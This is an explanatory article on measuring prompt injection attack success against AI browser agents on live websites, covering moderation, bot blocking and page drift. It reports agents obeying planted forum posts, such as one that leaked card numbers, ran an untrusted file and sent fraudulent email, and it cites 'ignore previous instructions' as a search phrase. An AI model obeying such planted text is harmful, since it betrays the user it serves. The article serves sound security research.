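# How page changes, content moderation and bot blocking distort prompt injection tests on live websites

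## How an injection test on a live website works

In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker needs no contact with the system or its user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weakness arises because many applications join the developer's instructions and third-party text into one passage of natural language, and the large language model that receives it cannot reliably tell the two apart.

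Browser agents, the AI systems that open web pages, read them and act on them for a user, also have this weakness, and it is more dangerous in them because they can click, type and send data as well as answer. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. At each step, the agent collects content from the current page, including any comments, advertisements and forum posts, and passes it to a language model together with the user's task. The model returns the next action, such as a click on a particular button. The agent carries it out and repeats the process on the resulting page.

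Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to find a good coffee grinder for under $100. The agent searches the web and may find a forum thread where hobbyists compare grinders. A researcher has planted a comment there that looks like another recommendation but contains instructions for any AI system reading the page to open a link and enter the user's email address. If the agent does so, the attack has succeeded. The researcher repeats the test many times and calculates the attack success rate (ASR), the share of runs in which the attack succeeds.

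An ASR means little unless one knows what its author counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) covers the related case of users who try to talk a model out of its own rules. It calculates that an attack that works on 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. So one researcher could report 1% and another 60% for the same model and attack, depending on whether they count single attempts or goals reached within 90 attempts. In the grinder example, the rates are per run, and a run is one errand by one agent.

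The grinder thread test is live because the thread is on a public website that the researcher does not control. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, with planted Reddit posts about an invented refrigerator. In a self-hosted test, the researchers run copies or imitations of real websites themselves. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and of a Reddit-style forum, and planted text only where an ordinary user could post. Shapira and colleagues built a small travel site called City-Explorer and left their comments there. On such a site, no moderator deletes the comment, no bot filter blocks the agent, and the page changes only when the researchers change it. Self-hosting gives researchers control and protects bystanders, but it also removes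 most of what could stop the attack on a public site before the agent reads the planted text.

### The five events a successful attack needs

Shapira and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: the attacker injects the text, the agent perceives it, the model interprets it as a command, and the agent executes the command. These stages are enough to describe a test that uses comments on the tester's own website. On someone else's website, much can go wrong between injection and perception, so it helps to split the path into five events.

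The planted text must survive (S), meaning that it is still publicly visible when the agent visits. Moderators or automatic filters may have removed it by then. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections in a large public archive of web pages. Only 220 of these (1.8%) came from user posts such as forum comments, while site operators themselves had put up about four fifths. The low share from user posts may mean that few people plant injections there, but it could also reflect moderation, because the archive would not include comments that moderators removed before the crawler visited.

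Next, the agent must gain access to the page (A). It has to find and open the thread, and the site has to allow the visit. Li and colleagues picked an obscure product partly so that a search would turn up their posts without flooding busy pages that real shoppers read. A site may openly refuse an automated visitor, or it may return a page that loads normally but contains a puzzle or an empty shell instead of the thread.

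The page that the site serves to the agent must also contain the injected text (V). A forum may show the newest comments to one visitor and the most popular to another, or fold a long thread after the first twenty replies. The researcher can then still see the comment on the site, while the agent gets a page without it.

Then the text must enter the agent's input (R). This event is called exposure, and loading the page does not guarantee it. An agent may read the top of a page and never scroll. Shapira and colleagues note that agents that read only a page's underlying structure can miss content that appears as an image, so the same page may expose one agent to the text and not another. Exposure can also fail outside browsers. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) turn existing tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests. They found that software around the model could give it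 a structured copy of the data instead of the text they had altered, so their logs could record a delivery even though the model may never have received the planted words.

Finally, the agent must comply and finish the attacker's task (C). Agents often comply without finishing. In tests by Evtimov and colleagues, the planted text drew agents away from the user's task in 17% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and its setup, but no agent completed the attacker's goal in more than about one case in six. Agents have become more capable since then, so the highest completion rate is probably higher now.

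Compliance also depends heavily on the injection's wording. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven agents. When an automated search could revise the text, with up to 64 attempts per task, the range rose to 30.66% to 95.41%. Some of that rise comes from better text and some from more attempts. A compliance rate therefore describes an agent together with a particular text and task, rather than a fixed trait of the agent.

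### The formula

End-to-end ASR is the number of successes divided by all runs started, including those in which the agent never saw the injection. It equals the product of five probabilities, each taken among the runs that got past the events before it (the upright bar means "given"):

End-to-end ASR = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(V | S, A) × P(R | S, A, V) × P(C | S, A, V, R)

Conditional ASR is the number of successes divided by the runs with exposure, which is the last factor alone. With invented figures for the grinder thread, 1,000 runs would thin out like this:

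| Event | Probability, given the events before it | Runs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| S: the comment survives | 0.70 | 700 |
| A: the agent gets access | 0.80 | 560 |
| V: its version holds the comment | 0.90 | 504 |
| R: the comment enters its input | 0.75 | 378 |
| C: it complies and finishes | 0.40 | 151 |

The end-to-end ASR is 151 out of 1,000, or 0.15, and the conditional ASR is 151 out of 378, or 0.40. Each of the first four losses is modest, but together they remove more than three fifths of the runs.

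*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-factor form of the same equation for AI systems that read and edit code, with ASR equal to reach times compliance. Two factors are enough because the researchers planted the file in the code repository themselves, so survival, access and version are not in doubt. In the repositories with the simplest structure, the agent opened the planted file in 92.1% of sessions and ran the attacker's script in 47.6% of those, which gives an ASR of about 44%.

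The multiplication is exact only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Multiplying a survival rate from one study by a compliance rate from another can easily give the wrong result. Suppose half of the planted comments are blunt and half are subtle. Blunt comments survive moderation 50% of the time, and agents obey 60% of those they read. Subtle comments survive 90% of the time, and agents obey 20%. The average survival rate is 70% and the average compliance rate is 40%, which gives a product of 28%. But moderators removed more of the effective comments, so compliance among the survivors is about 34% and the true product is 24%.

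The formula also assumes that the agent would not do what the attacker wants without the injection. A shopping agent might open the link anyway if it leads to a real shop. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any attack whose success condition is met in a run without an injection.

### Two questions a test can answer

Conditional ASR measures how susceptible an agent is once it reads the planted text. End-to-end ASR comes closer to measuring how often this kind of attack works in the world, at least for the site, placement and period of the test.

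Li and colleagues count successes only from the point where the agent is already on the planted post. They note that a determined attacker could make exposure likely by posting in bulk on popular pages, but they did not do this because it would disrupt real communities. Once on the post, Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave up the user's private details, including card numbers, in 10 out of 10 trials. That is a conditional ASR of 100%, though a sample this small is also consistent with a true rate of around 70%, and it does not measure how often a shopper's agent would land on such a post. When the researchers gave the agent the link to the malicious website directly, the attack failed in all 10 trials, which they attribute to the agent's trust in well-known platforms. Whatever the reason, compliance depended on how the agent reached the site, so even a conditional ASR applies only to the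 route tested.

Other researchers design their tests so that the agent is always exposed to the planted content. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw agent, splits certain attacks into a first phase, in which the agent saves the planted content to its stored files, and a second phase, in which it acts on that content. To measure the second phase separately, the experimenters put the content in the files beforehand, so the first phase always succeeded. This method isolates the agent's susceptibility, but it can't show how often the agent would take in the content in practice.

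Confusing the questions is most misleading when a rate is low. An end-to-end ASR of zero can mean that the agent read the planted text and resisted it, or that it never encountered the text. Wang and colleagues recorded no successful attack against CaMeL, a defence that makes the agent plan its actions before it sees outside data. They warn that many of those runs never reached the planted text, and they do not treat the zero as proof that the defence resisted every attack.

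### When a loss of exposure is a confound

A factor confounds a comparison of ASRs between agents, dates or sites if it changes the measured ASR, differs between the groups compared, and is not itself what the researcher set out to compare. Deleted comments and blocked agents are often called confounds, but they are confounds only when they meet all three conditions.

A factor that lowers exposure equally everywhere does not meet this definition. If the researcher asks how often attacks work in the world, the factor is a step on the causal path, and a run in which the comment disappeared counts as a failed attack. If the researcher asks how susceptible the agent is, the same run is missing data and should not be recorded as a failure, because nobody knows what the agent would have done with a comment it never read.

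In coding experiments by Day and colleagues, moving the planted text from the second directory level of a repository to the third and then the fourth lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 38% to 24% to 8.5%. The agent opened the deeper files less often, and at the fourth level it was also less likely to comply. Because depth lowers the ASR partly by making the agent less likely to open the file, correcting for whether it did so would remove much of the effect under study.

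Now suppose that moderators delete the grinder comment halfway through a two-week study with 100 runs a week. With the other figures as before, the first week produces 54 exposures and about 22 successes, and the second week produces none of either. The end-to-end ASR over both weeks is 11%, and the conditional ASR is still about 40%. If the study tests a single agent and doesn't compare the weeks, the deletion isn't a confound. If two agents take turns throughout, each loses half its exposures, so the comparison is still fair but rests on less data. But if the researcher tests one agent in the first week and the other in the second, the deletion is confounded with the choice of agent, and even two identical agents would have end-to-end ASRs of 22% and zero.

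A site that blocks one agent and not another needs no such accident of timing. Let two agents comply equally often, at 0.40, and let the forum admit one of them on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. Their end-to-end ASRs are 15% and 4%. Anyone who reads those figures as susceptibility will conclude that one agent is about four times as safe, when the whole difference lies in the forum's treatment of them. For that question the blocking is a confound. For the question about the world it is part of the answer, provided that the forum treats ordinary users' agents as it treated the researcher's. (Statistics textbooks mostly reserve "confounder" for a common cause of the factor under study and the outcome. On that stricter usage, blocking that an agent's own identity triggers would be a mediator, an intermediate step between the agent and the result.)

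Published results show this kind of unequal exposure. Wang and colleagues report each result twice, once over all attacks and once without the attacks they confirmed had never reached their position, which is close to the split between end-to-end and conditional ASR. On AppWorld, a simulated set of consumer apps, an undefended agent had an ASR of 50.0% over all attacks and 58.5% over the remainder. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to keep outside content apart from the user's instructions, scored 2.1% and 25.0%. The 25.0% is very weak evidence because it represents one success in four attacks, the other 44 having never reached their position. The results are more reliable on VitaBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. There, the undefended agent scored 45.9% and Meta-SecAlign 11.8% over all attacks, but excluding the unreached attacks changes the scores to 47.0% and 35.7% and narrows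 the gap from 34 percentage points to 11. The defence may not explain even the remaining gap, because Meta-SecAlign ran on a different underlying model from the undefended agent, and Wang and colleagues did not test that model without the special training.

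## Planted text that moderators and filters remove

The grinder example assumed that 70% of planted comments were still on the forum when the agent arrived. Measuring this share would require tracking planted posts on public sites, but most of the available evidence concerns ordinary posts on Reddit, where outsiders can see that a moderator has removed something.

### How a post disappears

Reddit has more than a million communities called subreddits, each with its own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. According to *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), the site began in 2005 with very little intervention and introduced volunteer moderators in 2008. In 2015 it built in AutoModerator, a formerly external program that applies rules a subreddit's moderators write in advance.

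When someone submits a planted comment, automatic filters can check its words and links and the account's age and reputation, then delete the comment or hold it until a moderator approves it. If it gets through, any reader can report it. Human moderators review the reports and anything else they come across. Reddit's own staff and site-wide spam systems can also remove a post or suspend the account behind it.

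Moderators told Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) that removing a Reddit comment sometimes removes its replies automatically. Of the 4.6 million removed comments the two collected for *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, 1.05 million (23%) were replies to other removed comments. The grinder comment could therefore disappear because the comment above it was removed for rudeness. A researcher who recorded only the disappearance might conclude that moderators had caught the injection.

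Researchers may not notice when a site removes their planted text. When a moderator removes a Reddit comment, the public sees "removed" in place of the text, but the person who posted it can usually still see the original while logged in. Some sites also shadowban accounts, hiding everything they post from everyone else. Researchers who check a comment from the account that posted it can therefore count it as live for days after it has disappeared for other users. An agent tested during that time never sees the injection, but its log can look the same as if it had resisted. Checking the thread from a logged-out browser at the time of each run avoids this mistake.

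### Why fresh research accounts are likely to be caught

Researchers often create new accounts for an experiment, and many of Reddit's filters check for new accounts. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million public messages from January 2021 to December 2025 in which Reddit moderators told a named user why they had removed something. Bots wrote 10.2 million of these messages. In 5.6 million of the bot messages (55%), the reason was that the account had too little karma (points earned from other users' votes), was too new, or was unverified.

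The same paper gives a finer breakdown of about 242,000 removed posts. Insufficient karma was the reason for 87,123 removals and a new account for 24,266, together 46% of the total. Spam was the reason for 13,394. A researcher's comment can therefore be removed because the account has no history, even if the comment doesn't look like spam.

These figures are shares of explained removals, so they don't show how likely a new account's post is to be removed. Estimating that would also require knowing how many posts from new accounts stayed up. The figures also leave out removals without a public explanation. Bots explain removals automatically and people often don't, so the data probably overstate the role of account rules. When moderators used their personal accounts to explain removals, only 15% of the explanations concerned the poster's account, and about 18% concerned spam or scams.

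Account rules also vary by subreddit. Zhou and colleagues traced the bots' account-related messages to 2,715 of the 61,261 subreddits in their data. The same comment, posted on the same day, could be removed at once in one subreddit and stay up for months in another. If filters catch a research account, that is also weak evidence that they would catch an attacker whose account is years old. The results of such a test apply to the particular combination of text, account and subreddit used.

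### What moderators remove

Moderators remove few comments overall. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, followed 1.8 million comments in 56 subreddits for about a week each and found that moderators had removed 1.84% of them. The rate ranged from zero in some subreddits to 21.74% in another. It was lower in the non-English communities, down to 0.23% in the French ones.

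If the grinder comment were an average comment, it would have about a 98% chance of lasting the week. But it comes from a new account and tells its reader to open a link, and either feature may draw attention. Many injections look much like a comment that Ye and colleagues describe, which politely advised someone in a Minecraft subreddit to contact a helper on Instagram. The comment was removed, even though software that scores offensive language rated it almost perfectly harmless. The researchers think moderators removed it as self-promotion.

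In general, being polite does little to protect a comment from removal. The same kind of software rated 82% of the removed comments as inoffensive. Annotators also reviewed removed comments from a subreddit about stocks and settled on a reason for 111 of them: 54 lacked context or effort, 36 were uncivil, and 21 were spam or self-promotion.

Ye and colleagues found it hard to predict from a comment's text whether moderators would remove it. They trained a classifier on about 1.3 million English comments. Given one removed comment and one kept comment, it would rank the removed one as more suspect about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is that moderators are inconsistent, leaving up some highly offensive comments and removing some harmless ones. Researchers who want a survival rate therefore have to post the text and track whether it stays up.

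The share of comments that moderators remove seems to change little with a subreddit's size. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared 107,006 subreddits and found that a community with ten times as many active users has roughly 13 to 15 times as many removals. But the number of comments grows about as fast as removals do. Communities of the same size still differed a good deal, and the contentious ones tended to need more moderation of every kind.

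This result is an average over all comments, so it can't show whether a larger audience makes injections more likely to be reported. A comment addressed to AI systems is odd enough that each extra reader may add to the chance that somebody reports it, whereas an ordinary joke about coffee is probably no more likely to be reported with a million readers than with a thousand.

### How quickly removals happen

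Most removals seem to come early. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert stored public Reddit comments as they appeared between May 2016 and March 2017, and looked up each one again 24 hours later. By then moderators had removed 4,605,947 of them. The removal rate can't be calculated from this count without the total number of comments followed. A single check at 24 hours also can't show whether a comment lasted one minute or 23 hours, and it misses anything moderators removed on the second day. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert rely on their own earlier work for the claim that most rule-breaking comments are removed within the first day.

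Ye and colleagues waited longer, checking for removals seven days after posting. They chose seven days as a compromise between completeness and effort, after a preliminary study suggested that removals are most frequent in the first three days (they give no percentage). To test that choice, they rechecked 452,000 comments more than two months after posting. Of the comments that moderators had removed by then, 92.89% were already gone at the seven-day check. At their overall removal rate, that is about 18 removals per 1,000 comments in the first week and one or two more over the following weeks.

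Both studies probably miss the fastest removals, because they start with comments that have appeared in Reddit's public stream. A comment that a filter blocks at submission may never appear there. For a new research account, being blocked at submission could be the most common outcome.

The timings are also old, and moderators have had years to change their tools. The newer data from Zhou and colleagues can't update the timings, because they track what users did after a removal, not how long the post had been up. The written rules seem fairly stable, at least over a few months. Ye and colleagues checked their subreddits' rules for seven and a half months and found edits to fewer than 1% of them per week. Many of those edits only changed punctuation or capital letters. But a published injection test might prompt moderators to tighten their rules, and an average over ordinary months wouldn't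 reflect that.

### From removal to missed runs

Suppose that moderators remove 20% of the remaining planted posts each day. After one day 80% are left, after two days 64%, and after five days 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 33%. A researcher who plants the posts on day 0 and spreads the runs evenly over days 0 to 4 will find the following shares still live:

100%, 80%, 64%, 51% and 41%

The average is 67%. So a third of the runs meet a missing post, even though the posts were all up when the test began. More generally, if a fraction q of the remaining posts disappears each day and the runs are spread evenly over n days starting on day 0, the share of runs that meet a live post is:

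(1 − (1 − q)^n) / (nq)

This is the survival factor, P(S), in the formula for end-to-end ASR. It depends as much on when the researcher runs the tests as on the moderators. It would be 100% if all the runs took place on day 0 and 41% if they all took place on day 4.

The assumption of a constant daily rate matters too. The Reddit evidence points to removals that are heavily concentrated at the start, and the same number of removals can cost very different numbers of runs. In each of the cases below, 33% of the posts are left on day 5:

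| When the removals happen | Share of runs that meet a live post |
|---|---|
| All at submission, before any run | 33% |
| All between the runs of day 0 and day 1 | 46% |
| 20% of the remaining posts each day | 67% |
| All after the last run on day 4 | 100% |

A researcher who checks the posts only once, at the end, can't tell these cases apart. The survival factor could be anything from a third to one.

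The number of posts also matters. With hundreds of posts, the share of runs that find a live one will be close to 67% in the constant-rate case. With a single post, the share can be far from 67%, because either every run on a given day finds the post or none does. There is a 41% chance that the post outlasts the test and every run finds it, and a 20% chance that it disappears after the first day and only a fifth of the runs find it. A hundred runs against one post therefore provide only one observation of moderation, although they provide a hundred of the agent.

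### The refrigerator posts

The best-known live test on Reddit avoided most of these problems. Li and colleagues built a convincing website for a fictional refrigerator, with detailed specifications, a privacy notice and a form that asked for card details. They registered a domain name, had Google index the site, and wrote a few Reddit posts that linked to it. Some posts only told the agent to go to the site and finish the user's request there. Others looked like advertisements, with pictures, and appeared in "AI Fridge", a subreddit the researchers had created.

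The card theft succeeded in all 10 trials that started from Reddit and in none that started from a direct link. Two other attacks also started from Reddit. In one, Anthropic's Computer Use agent downloaded and ran an untrustworthy file in all 10 trials. In the other, it sent a fraudulent email from the user's account, also in all 10 trials.

None of these results shows how long such posts last. The trials began with the agent already on a post, and all ten card trials used the same post, so it only had to stay up until they finished.

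Several features of the test probably also made the posts less likely to be removed. The obscure topic, which spared real shoppers, also meant that few people would see the posts and report them. The Reddit post only led to the outside website that contained the harmful request, which the researchers say helps such posts avoid detection and bans. Anyone who creates a subreddit can moderate it, so the researchers presumably moderated "AI Fridge" themselves, and only Reddit's site-wide systems and staff were likely to remove anything.

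None of this would hold for a comment in a popular Reddit thread about refrigerators. The subreddit might reject the account before anyone saw the comment. Otherwise, thousands of readers could report the comment, which might last anywhere from ten minutes to two years.

An attacker who posted in bulk, as Li and colleagues envisage, might overcome removals, since only one post has to be up when an agent visits. But spammers also post the same text many times, and a filter that recognizes one copy can remove the others. If that happens, fifty copies may offer little more exposure than one. Testing this would require posting at scale in real communities.

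In the refrigerator experiment, Li and colleagues compared posts with different wording, pictures and subreddit names. The simplest posts worked best. They were plain text that told the agent to visit a website and gave hardly any reason. A human moderator would probably find such a post suspicious, or at least too thin to keep. If so, moderators would remove the most effective posts first, and the compliance rate measured in quiet subreddits would be too high for the posts that survive elsewhere. A more elaborate advertisement might stay up longer but persuade fewer agents. The experiment can't show which of these effects matters more, because the posts never had to survive on a busy page.

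### Injections already on the web

Researchers can also look for injections that other people have planted and see how long they have been there. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, which maintains a large public archive of web pages. They found injections on 9,676 pages and traced many of them back through older archived copies.

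Only 1.8% of the injections, on 127 pages, came from user posts, the kind of content moderators deal with. Another 17.6% were in content that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements. Site operators had put up the rest, and more than half of those were in HTTP headers, the technical information that accompanies a page but that browsers don't display. A forum moderator wouldn't see those injections or have a reason to look for them.

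The survey may also undercount prompt injections in user posts. Common Crawl has poor coverage of social media feeds and pages that require a login. The researchers searched for known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, so they would have missed a planted product recommendation that didn't use them.

Khodayari and colleagues checked Internet Archive copies of the same pages to see how long the injections had been in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, compared with 77% at six months and 66% at twelve months. They conclude that many injections are long-lived, which is true of the injections they found.

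The search started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and looked backwards, so if someone planted a comment in March and a moderator deleted it the next day, the sample doesn't include it. The 66% is therefore not the chance that an injection lasts a year.

Suppose people plant 100 injections on a forum every day for a year, and moderators remove 90 of each day's 100 by the next day but never remove the other 10. A researcher who searches the forum on the last day finds that day's 100 injections and 10 from each of the previous 364 days, or 3,740 in all. Of these, 2,740 (73%) were already there three months earlier, even though only 10% of planted injections survive their first day. The search misses almost all the short-lived injections because each was online for a day at most.

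Missing archive copies raise the figures a little further. About 11% of the pages had no usable copy from twelve months earlier, and Khodayari and colleagues say these were mainly new or short-lived pages. Counting them as pages without an injection at that time lowers the twelve-month figure from 66% to 59%.

Rechecking injections after finding them avoids survivorship bias, at least from the date of the search. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked 4,608 injections that they had found in the visible or hidden elements of a page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page, including some found through two other search services. They found that 1,583 (34%) were gone. Roughly three months had passed since the main crawl, so the loss is equivalent to about half a percent per day.

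Three months before the crawl, 93% of pages already had their injection, but only about 66% of the HTML injections could still be found three months after it. Part of the gap may come from searching backward in one case and forward in the other. Part must come from the backward figure also including pages with injections in HTTP headers, which operators may rarely change. Even the forward figure is weak evidence about moderation, because Khodayari and colleagues mention altered forms and expired listings among the reasons for the losses, and taking down a job listing once the vacancy is filled is not moderation.

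Some of the injections that seemed to be missing may still have been on the pages. Khodayari and colleagues first loaded the pages in an automated browser with no visible window, and they note that a site may show such a browser something different. They therefore loaded pages again in a browser with a normal window and checked them by hand. This should have caught many of the injections that were still there, although a site can also vary its content by a visitor's location or login.

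An injection can also seem to disappear from a site that nobody has changed. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site operator could show an injection only to particular AI agents and give everyone else a harmless page. An operator could also show one to crawlers but not to ordinary browsers, and that injection would appear in the October crawl and be missing in January.

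## Pages and tasks that change over time

A planted comment can stay on a forum for months and still no longer test an agent as intended. The text around the comment can change, the comment can move to a different position, the site's layout or functions can change, and the user's task can expire. The comment remains on the site through all of these changes, so a researcher who checks only that it is still visible will miss them. Developers also update the agent itself, which matters most to anyone who repeats a test.

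### Drift in the grinder thread

Suppose a thread holds nine friendly recommendations on Monday, and a planted comment reads like a tenth. By Thursday, another member has replied that the link looks like a scam. An agent that opens the thread then reads both the planted comment and the warning, and may be less likely to comply (C). New text can also help the attacker, for example if someone thanks the poster for a useful link.

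The comment's position also changes. Suppose the forum lists the newest comments first, shows 20 to a page and gets six new ones a day. The planted comment is 19th after three days, still on the first page, and 25th after four, on the second. If the agent opens only the first page, it misses the comment in 60% of the runs in a ten-day test with the same number of runs each day, even though no moderator has removed or edited it. In those runs the forum serves the agent a page without the text, so the version factor (V) for the test falls from 1 to 0.4. If the forum listed the oldest comments first, the planted comment would stay where it was.

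A comment that moves down the first page but stays on it is lost at exposure (R) instead, because some agents and tools read only part of a page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, placed codes at known depths of test pages and found that xAI's search tool returned only the codes in the first half megabyte, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools returned codes from throughout a two-megabyte page. The median homepage they measured was 158 KB, so this limit would affect only very long threads. An agent that never scrolls would miss the comment much sooner.

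A redesign of the forum can affect every event except survival. If the search box moves behind an icon, the agent may never find the thread (A). If the new layout moves replies to a separate page, the agent gets a thread without the comment (V). The forum might also start loading comments with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. An ordinary browser agent would still see them, but Chen and colleagues found that the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not read text added by scripts (R). If the forum stops making links in comments clickable, an agent that tries to comply may be unable to finish (C).

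Finally, suppose that the user asked for a grinder under $100 in a sale that ends on November 30, and the test runs in December. The agent may give up before it opens the thread, which lowers access (A). It may also keep looking and open threads that it would otherwise have skipped. This is at least plausible, since *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that web agents tend to take much longer on tasks that they fail. Compliance could change too, since the agent may be more likely to follow a planted link when it has found nothing else. It is therefore hard to predict whether an expired task raises or lowers the ASR.

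### Expired tasks in WebVoyager

The most careful records of drift come from live benchmarks, which are sets of tasks on public websites that researchers use to compare browser agents. The benchmarks below measure success at ordinary tasks, such as finding the right recipe or flight. None of them tests injections, so their results apply to injection tests only partly and by inference. An agent that can't reach a page can't read a comment on it, so drift that stops ordinary tasks should often lower access and exposure too. The benchmarks don't show whether drift makes an agent more or less likely to obey a planted instruction.

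WebVoyager (2024) has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Akkil and colleagues audited it and found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates. One is to find a hotel in Bali for January 1 to 4, 2024, a stay no site can offer any more. If all these tasks expired and nobody repaired them, an agent that completed every other task would score about 88%.

A common fix is to move the dates forward. The Agent-E paper added eight months to each date, but many other papers give no details. How far the dates move affects difficulty, because some booking sites make the agent click through a calendar month by month, so later dates take more clicks.

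Other teams dropped tasks. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, excluded 55 that they labelled impossible. The team behind Skyvern, another agent, excluded only 8 but made many of the remaining tasks easier. For example, it lowered the rating required for a cookie recipe from five stars to 4.5.

These exclusions are large enough to change a ranking. Browser Use reported success on 89% of its 588 tasks, and Skyvern on 85.8% of its 635. If both had counted every dropped task as a failure, their scores would be about 81% and 85%, and Skyvern would lead. This is a worst case, because the agents might have completed some of the dropped tasks. The two teams also judged success differently.

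Researchers disagree about which tasks have expired. Akkil and colleagues consider many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use left out to be difficult rather than expired. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 588-task set based on Browser Use's, describes the 55 as outdated and says changing their dates wouldn't fix them. An agent's score can't show which view is right, since the agent fails whether a task is expired or too difficult.

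An injection test that used WebVoyager's tasks would inherit these choices. An agent that needs a five-star recipe may have to open several pages of results, any of which could contain planted text. With the easier wording, it may stop at the first page. The agent's exposure to planted text could then fall even if the injection and the agent stayed the same.

Akkil and colleagues wrote stricter rules for their own version, Emergence WebVoyager, which has 535 tasks. Each date is set relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead, and a script fills in the actual date. A task about finding locksmiths that are "open now" became one about finding those open at 10 a.m. Each task also names the website the agent must use. When a task becomes impossible, Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing it and recalculating all earlier scores without it.

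Under these rules Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. This gap doesn't measure drift, because Akkil and colleagues also removed tasks that barely need a web agent (about 15% of the original set, by their estimate) and added harder ones. OpenAI had dropped an unknown number of tasks, and how it judged success is also unknown. Isolating the effect of expiry would require running one agent at the same time on the same tasks with and without the date repairs, and Akkil and colleagues report no such comparison.

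### Replacing tasks and dating results

In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They objected that WebVoyager covers few sites, that its automatic judge often disagrees with human judges, and that many of its tasks are easy. A simple program that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

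Drift was a further concern. They drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection that includes a recorded route through a website for each task. They found that 47% of the tasks were either invalid or had an outdated route. The new set keeps 167 Mind2Web tasks as they were and 24 in rewritten form, and takes the other 109 from a related benchmark or from the researchers' own writing. (They also left out sites with strong bot protection.)

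An outdated route may have little effect on a test of ordinary task success, because the agent can find another way to the same answer. In an injection test, it can matter as much as an impossible task. The researcher plants the comment on a page the agent is likely to visit, and if the site's current route bypasses that page, the agent finishes the task without seeing the injection. The 47% figure doesn't separate outdated routes from invalid tasks, so it can't show how often this would happen.

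Xue and colleagues say they will replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, whereas the Emergence rules remove expired tasks and recalculate the scores. Removal keeps old and new scores comparable, but it shrinks the set and works only if everyone has published a result for each task. Replacement keeps the set at 300 tasks. But Online-Mind2Web grades difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, and two eight-step tasks can involve very different pages, one full of user comments and the other with none. For an injection test, a replacement would have to match the old task's chance of exposing the agent to an injection as well as its difficulty.

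Results can go out of date even when tasks are well maintained. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present 420 tasks, each combining work on several of 108 websites, and warn that absolute scores will drift as the sites change. To slow this drift, they avoided fixed dates and exact values, accepted more than one right answer, and left only about a week between writing a task's scoring notes and testing agents on it. They advise reporting the test date with any score.

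They also mention a smaller problem, which would affect injection tests directly. In CAP, an AI judge opens the web pages that the agent cites to check its answer, but a page may have changed since the agent read it. A researcher who opens the grinder thread after a failed run to see whether the comment was there can have the same problem. The comment may have been on the first page when the agent visited at nine and moved to the second by noon. The researcher can only be sure what the agent received if the test recorded it.

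Liu and colleagues responded to drift by testing all their models within the same period. This makes the comparison between those models fairer, since the websites were roughly the same for each, but it doesn't help anyone compare the scores with next year's.

### Recreating old versions of a site

Many things can change at once on a live site, so a fall in the score can't be traced to any one of them. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the effect of the interface by building three websites: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Each has six versions with the same content. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web, with features such as a search box at the bottom of the page. Versions 3 and 4 imitate sites from the years in between, and version 5 has the icons and pop-up advertisements of a modern site. Version 6 is a plain, minimal design for the encyclopedia and the news site,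 and an existing research interface for the shop.

All six versions use the same 231 goals, so any consistent difference between them must come from the interface. People completed 97.1% of the test goals on every version, which shows that all six were usable.

The agents ran on small open models. Some received a page's HTML, while others received screenshots on which software had labeled the buttons and links. The table gives each agent's lowest and highest success rate across the six versions, without extra training.

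| Model | With HTML | With labelled screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | 20.4% to 27.8% | 2.6% to 21.4% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B Thinking | 10.4% to 15.2% | 1.3% to 12.3% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6% to 19.7% | 7.4% to 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 17.1% to 22.6% | text only |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 26.2% to 32.0% | text only |

A sixth model, Llama-3.1 8B, completed almost nothing without training. Ishmam and Marino conclude that image-based agents are more vulnerable to interface change than text-based agents. Results for the two Qwen VL models clearly support this, but Gemma-3 varied by about seven percentage points with either kind of input. The differences between versions are also small for the text-based agents. Each version had 103 test goals, so five percentage points is about five goals.

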